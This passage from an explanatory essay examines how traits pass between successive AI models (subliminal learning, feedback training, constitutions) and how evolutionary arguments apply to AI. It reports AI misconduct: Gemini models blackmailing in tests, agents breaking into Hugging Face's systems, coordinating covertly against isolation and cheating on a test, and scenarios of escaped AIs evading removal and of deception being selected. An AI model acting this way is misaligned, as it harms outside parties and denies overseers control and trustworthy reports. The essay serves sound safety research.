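- Developers merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. This usually requires models that started from the same base, because otherwise the same weight does a different job in each.
- An old model scores or ranks a new model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

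When a model's feedback is used to train its successor, the successor can learn the model's judgements, even where the model's own conduct falls short of them. In the donor game, the successor would learn the assessment rule, which is used to judge other players' conduct. Anthropic uses feedback among other methods. Its model Claude ranks possible responses and writes training examples, and both can be used to train later versions of Claude.

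Models can pass on blind spots in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used the model that normally scores Claude's answers to choose training examples of an AI resisting a temptation to act unethically. These examples helped even less than ones chosen by a language model that only checked whether the AI had resisted. The researchers think the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of such situations.

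Habits can also survive much further training. Google DeepMind compared finished Gemini models with versions trained only on text and example answers, without the later reinforcement learning. The two scored similarly on most safety tests, but the reinforcement learning may never have rewarded unsafe behaviour. Further training in a game that rewards cheating would be a harder test of whether a cooperative habit lasts.

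### Habits that pass through visible text

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* traces two unwanted habits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026 and using blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The researchers trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the answers. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but they were much weaker when other developers' models had written them.

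The researchers then tried to remove the habits. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these with another model's answers removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail when they replaced or deleted the roughly 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Apparently Gemini's remaining answers were enough to pass on each habit. A developer who wants to stop a model from inheriting a bad norm may therefore need to supply examples of a better one.

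### Subliminal learning

A student can even pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers.
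2. They discarded replies that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal, and compared it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

The students often came to prefer the teacher's animal. When the researchers used politicians instead, one student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

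Someone inspecting the numbers would have had little chance of spotting the trait. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the lists of a teacher with a preference for pandas from the control's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the effect varied by animal and model. Students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait.

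The theoretical argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the outputs on some unrelated task respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this points the same way as Δ, take the product of the two:

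Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the task. If Δ came from a small training step towards generosity, the student's step will generally make the student more generous too.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output on a number task is a + b, and its donation is 2a + b.

| | a | b | Number output | Donation |
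| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, trained to donate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Student, trained only to match the teacher's number | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The student acquires 90% of the teacher's generosity, though its training data includes no donations. Suppose a different base model donates a − b. Training it to output the same number also gives a = b = 0.15, so its donation stays at zero.

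The argument applies to small training steps and a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs, but students in the main experiments see a filtered sample of text. It also doesn't show how large the effect will be.

### How robust is the effect?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that most of the effect comes from one direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity the same way. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost no preference for the animal. Instructions whose effect they couldn't reproduce with such a shift generally didn't transfer to the student.

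What a student inherits depends heavily on the training method. Most of these students learn through an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers, while students did so in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also largely disappeared at rank 32, falling from 50% to 13%, when the researchers removed the system prompt's sentence introducing the model as Qwen.

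Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, but later work has found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many combinations of small models and training settings, and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
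| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights therefore help transfer greatly but aren't required. Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so adapters aren't required either, at least in very small models.

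Their results slightly weaken Google DeepMind's conclusion that the different starting weights of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are evidence against subliminal learning. But transfer between models is usually weak, so visible habits in the answers remain the likelier explanation.

Much of the hidden signal seems to be specific to one set of weights. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher, by leaving selected numbers out of its training on random lists. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those that shared a training recipe but not a random seed.

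So whether hidden traits can pass easily between two successive releases from one developer depends on how the developer made the models. An update that continues training from the old weights meets the conditions for this, while a new model trained from scratch mostly doesn't. These experiments also cover only one handover, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists as an open question whether traits last through repeated distillation.

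### Training a written document into the weights

Developers also write down the values they want and train models on the text. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training and published the full constitution in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long.

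Because a model can recite a norm without following it, Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then tested them in a scenario the texts didn't cover. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that was harmlessness training and so encouraged the same behavior as the documents.

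The study also compared ways of teaching good conduct with example conversations. The figures are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misconduct afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| An AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| An AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

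The advice conversations did best, although they looked least like the tests. But their quality depended on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The researchers had picked Sonnet over the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to this kind of misconduct, so they were also choosing which predecessor the new model would learn from.

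Training on reasons might also help a student model tell punishment from greed, as a good written explanation does. But the evidence comes from ethical dilemmas with one AI, not from groups where misconduct earns more.

It isn't settled whether training on documents or training on conversations has the larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues found documents better than question-and-answer conversations at teaching the constitution's content. When Google DeepMind trained traits into Gemini 3 Flash with documents and then conversations, the conversations were effective at making the traits hold in new situations.

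A trained model can also depart from the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the text, teach something inconsistent with it, or miss unusual cases, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. People can still compare the model's behaviour with the document, but they have no such reference when a habit passes only from model to model.

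### Text and weights compared

| | Written text | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | Exact if copied, but rewriting loses conditions and readers interpret the words differently | Exact if copied, partial and uneven if distilled |
| Inspection | Anyone can read it | Requires tests of behaviour or internal activity |
| Reversal | Delete every copy | Restore older weights or retrain |
| Transfer between models | Any capable model can read it, though some may refuse to follow it | Copying needs the same architecture. Visible habits can pass between different models, hidden traits only weakly |
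| Speed | Immediate | Takes a training run |
| Cost | The model has to read it each time | Mostly paid once |
| Pressure from other agents | They may persuade an agent to rewrite it or ignore it | They can't change fixed weights, but can influence behaviour |

Researchers have measured parts of the first four rows, but most of these measurements did not involve cooperative norms. The entries on speed and cost follow from how the systems work. The last row is largely inference.

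Researchers can partly interpret a model's weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject. An AI investigator that could see the differences identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as often as one that could only question the model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to find and block a hidden trait without knowing what to look for. But the paper tests the method on one model, and the method assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a norm about when to refuse help.

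A model has to reread a written norm in every conversation, so training a long norm into the weights can take less compute, though text is more efficient for a short one. One set of stories from Kutasov and colleagues contained about 30 million tokens, roughly the same as 860 readings of the constitution. Training on a token takes more compute than reading it, but a popular model would soon have more than 860 conversations.

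Models may respond differently to social pressure. In Vaid's coding experiments, nearly all GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied an accepted shortcut, but no Claude Opus 5.5 agent did. The difference presumably came from the models' training, but this doesn't show that training Luna to follow the rule against shortcuts would have kept it from copying one. If agents keep training on the rewards they receive, the population can also change their weights.

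### One norm, inherited each way

Take the norm "donate unless the recipient defected without cause".

A successor that receives this sentence can follow it from the first round if it can see why the recipient refused. A later summary may drop "without cause", but anyone who compares the two versions can spot the missing words and put them back.

A successor that continues from its predecessor's weights can inherit a cooperative norm without being given a written statement of it. If further training rewards only the successor's own earnings, it may stop donating, or stop refusing to donate to cheats. Its developer would have to test it with each kind of recipient to find out. Restoring the old weights would bring the norm back but discard everything the model had learned since.

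Distillation could lose the exception for justified refusals without anyone noticing. Suppose a student trains on 1,000 of its teacher's decisions. In 100 of them the recipient had refused somebody, and 20 of those refusals were justified. A student that learns to refuse everyone who has ever refused would disagree with its teacher only in those 20 cases, so it would score 98% on a test made of similar cases. But it would have learned something close to image scoring, which is unstable.

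If the student learned from the teacher's unrelated outputs instead, it might acquire a general leaning towards generosity. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together, which makes this a little more plausible. The condition seems less likely to transfer, because the effect relies mostly on a single internal direction. Without the condition, the student would help everybody, including cheats. Merging the teacher with a model that always donates could have a similar result.

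When a model is trained on an older model's feedback, whether it learns to refuse cheats depends on how the older model judges refusals. If the older model disapproves of all refusals, it will train its successor to help cheats, even if the older model itself refuses them.

Kutasov and colleagues' results from training that included reasons suggest that a document explaining why it is fair to punish a cheat might preserve the condition best, but nobody has tried training on one in the donor game.

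No published experiment appears to have compared text and weights as ways of passing on a cooperative norm. Cook and colleagues compared learning within fixed weights and learning by training, but for skills that no agent benefited from abandoning. To compare text and weights directly, experimenters could start with one base model, give half of the populations the norm as a sentence, train the norm into the other half, and check that both halves follow it equally well at first. They could then add defectors, replace agents over many generations, and count how often each population still distinguishes a justified refusal to cooperate from a greedy one.

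## Are deployed AI systems subject to the same process?

Deployed AI systems are only partly subject to the same process. They differ from one another, pass some of their traits to their successors and stay in use for different lengths of time, so they loosely meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. But people decide much of what was left to chance and earnings in the experiments, and researchers disagree about how much protection that gives.

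### Releases as generations

In the donor game, strategies varied through chance and rewriting, but a new commercial model differs from the old one mostly because its developer wanted it to. The developer can study the old model's failures and train against them, whereas the donor game's newcomers never saw the strategies of the agents that had failed. An update can also change every copy of a model at once.

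Users choose models for their price, speed and skill, or out of habit, and few are likely to choose one for how it treats other people's agents. That trait can still become more or less common if it comes with something users do care about. Suppose half of all agents run on model A, which gives away 60% in some shared task, and half on model B, which gives away 40%. Because B is cheaper, its share grows to 70%, and the average amount given falls from 50% to 46%. B's developer then releases an update that gives away 55%, and the average rises to 56.5%. In the terms of Price's equation, selection lowered the average by 4 points and transmission raised it by 10.5. The developer's update changed the average more than all the users' choices did, and no experiment with copied strategies could have predicted it.

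The timing also differs because old and new models run side by side for a while, so a new model may meet agents that already hold a norm. Developers decide when to withdraw a model, and their reason need not be poor earnings. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model most involved, although that model had been highly capable.

The analogy works better for the prompts, tools and memories that people build around a model, which are numerous, easy to copy and quick to change. Pilgrim and colleagues designed the bankruptcies and rewritten prompts in their market to represent people who try out different agents, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well.

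### Breeding or natural selection?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AI over humans. In his account, competition pushes companies and armies to hand more and more work to AI agents, and the agents that do best will be those that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants this outcome. According to the philosopher Maarten Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Hendrycks thinks that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection.

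Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI is domesticated. People with foresight choose which systems to develop further, and they can choose docile ones even in a ruthless market. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry treats control over reproduction as the test of domestication. A dog that attacks a person rarely gets to breed, which is why most dogs are safe to live with. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. They call such AIs "feral".

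The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw much the same line in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, as did parasites of parasites, without anyone designing them.

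They think that AI development is edging towards the ecosystem side. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents and the system tests each new version. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, and that none of these agents reproduces outside the laboratory. He also answers several of their general arguments:

| Argument for alarm | Boudry's answer |
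| --- | --- |
| Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so nobody controls its reproduction | Thousands of separate breeders produced dog breeds and medieval crops, and their differing tastes make a single dangerous type less likely |
| Developers may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement and criminals for attack | People still choose these traits, so the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution |
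| Farmers don't breed animals for intelligence, but developers do select AI for it, which narrows the gap that lets people stay in control | Chess programs have outplayed every human for years without becoming harder to control |

The second answer is correct about the cause, but it gives little reason to expect a cooperative norm to survive. A breeder selects for what the breeder wants, and a user may want an agent that takes advantage of other people's agents. In the simulation with 512 users, users chose every switch of assistant themselves, and cooperation in large groups still collapsed. Domestication may make an AI loyal to its owner without making it considerate to anyone else. Boudry himself mentions dogs that people bred for aggression towards other animals.

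The chess comparison is even weaker. It shows that a system can be skilled without desiring power, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent may be able to run code and spend money, so people could lose control of it through an ordinary error.

Boudry published a shorter version of his case in *PNAS* in 2026, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports them. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the failure, yet a million users with one conversation each would see it about ten times. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked from outward behaviour for thousands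 of years. They did, but a single dog can do far less damage than a widely used AI system.

The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution also causes harm, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he supports the most obvious measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how near the danger is.

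Müller and colleagues expect that if some AIs escaped, attempts to eradicate them would favour the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a scan deletes all but the 1% of copies it can't detect, and the survivors multiply tenfold each month, the population is back to its old size in two months. Boudry accepts this argument but expects an arms race like the one against computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

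### Does deceiving people help a model spread?

In biology, deception spreads because it helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks that models that appear to deceive or protect themselves are continuing a story by following patterns in human text. *Instrumental succession* (2026) offers a similar explanation for apparent self-preservation.

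Even if this account of the behaviour's origin is right, selection can act on a trait whatever its origin. It would favour misleading people if doing so earned a model more successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case in which it would. Each AI designs its own successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people give them.

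The results differ from those for animals, whose mutations are small and random. Fitness may not rise, because an AI could design a less fit successor, which could then design an even less fit one. An AI's long-run success also depends less on its own fitness than on how good its descendants are at designing successors. Suppose A receives enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants receives enough for only one. B and all its descendants receive enough for two. After ten generations, A's line has three members and B's has 1,024.

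Fitness climbs to the highest value within reach if we further assume that it has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanged copies. If people reward apparent quality, and deception adds to it, selection favours deception as well as real ability. For example, suppose people rate two equally able AIs at 10 and 12, and the difference is due to deception. If their descendants are just like them, the deceptive line grows from half of the population to 86% in ten generations.

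Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective task instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for flattering a judge. But a charge per token is also objective, and it made accuracy collapse in Pilgrim's market. An objective measure protects people only if it covers everything they care about and the AIs can't tamper with it.

The AIs in Harris's model don't communicate or respond to one another, so they can't have norms. The model is therefore relevant to whether selection could make AIs deceptive towards people, but not to whether they would cooperate with one another.

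### Danger without selfishness

Hendrycks and Boudry both give selfishness a central place. Hendrycks predicts that selection will produce it, and Boudry predicts that breeding will prevent it. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that emphasis in their 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, published in *Philosophy of Science*.

That collapse shows that selection can do harm even when no agent is selfish. The agents knew nothing of the charge, so they could not have been scheming to avoid it. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, since the agents saved money and delivered little of value.

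A cooperative norm could fail in the same way. Checking whether a recipient had a good reason for refusing to help someone uses extra tokens. If users favour cheap agents, they may get agents that skip the check, even though nobody wanted to abolish justified punishment. Depending on the model, such an agent might then help everyone or no one. Domestication would not prevent this, because the users are the breeders and cheap agents are what they selected for.

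### What would settle the dispute?

Another example of an AI misleading somebody would settle little, since Boudry could attribute it to imitation, and Müller and colleagues already accept that deception may come from training. Boudry has said he would count a case as Darwinian if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and if deceptiveness was inherited and gave an advantage in the environment where selection takes place.

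To observe this, someone would have to know which systems descend from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep such records for prompts, memories, tools and added or merged weights. They would also check each system for the working parts of an evolutionary loop:

- It can create new copies or instances on its own.
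- Its prompts, memories, code or weights persist and can be inherited.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, markets or the need to evade removal favour some variants.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud services.

Records alone would not be enough. Boudry cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended, as evidence that domestication works. But scores would also improve if selection favoured models that misbehave only in situations the tests don't cover. A better test would be one that developers never use to choose or train models. If misconduct on that test also fell with each release, Boudry's view would gain support. If it rose there while falling on the familiar tests, and the variants that misbehaved more on it left more successors, Müller and colleagues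 would have evidence for their view. They would still need a neutral control to rule out transmission bias.

### Shared practices among agents at work

The incident that led OpenAI to lock away a model's weights is the most striking case so far of agents developing practices of their own. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. In a few days the agents developed common ways of naming themselves, asking for help and telling one another to wait. Pillay's *TIME* article *AI Is Developing a Culture of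 Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (2026) reported that researchers now face the risk of AI systems developing their own cultures.

The agents often cooperated. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, much as a donor gives something up for others. They often gave up little, however, because the agents who asked for volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left. The agents also cooperated to cheat on the test, which harmed an outside company, so a strong norm of mutual help among agents is not necessarily good for anyone else.

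These agents were still domesticated by Boudry's standard, since OpenAI had started every run. Control over reproduction evidently didn't guarantee control over behaviour. But the incident wasn't natural selection between AIs. AI systems have copied themselves in other experiments, and Müller and colleagues say even that is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Practices mostly spread among agents working at the same time, which is different from inheritance across generations. A practice can spread through 1,000 agents in a day and disappear when they stop. On 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including several that had been coordinating the others, and activity fell sharply.

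Two events came closer to inheritance. One agent gave its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, and the recipient later directed hundreds of others. OpenAI also started more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the messages quickly joined in. These newcomers learned from text that earlier agents had left, as in the donor game, but nothing suggests that the most successful agents were copied more often.

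Agents also resumed communicating within days of losing their messages in early July, when staff rebuilt the system that held the messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such message to a training run in May. OpenAI believes that the habit grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, and it found that severe cases became more common during one training run. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's account alone. If it is right, the inclination to communicate was in the weights, so deleting the messages removed the agents' particular conventions, but agents with the same weights could invent new ones.

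Locking away the weights blocks the most direct way for the habit to pass to a later model. That model could still pick up the habit if its developer repeated the training that produced it, or if the model learned from records of what the agents did.
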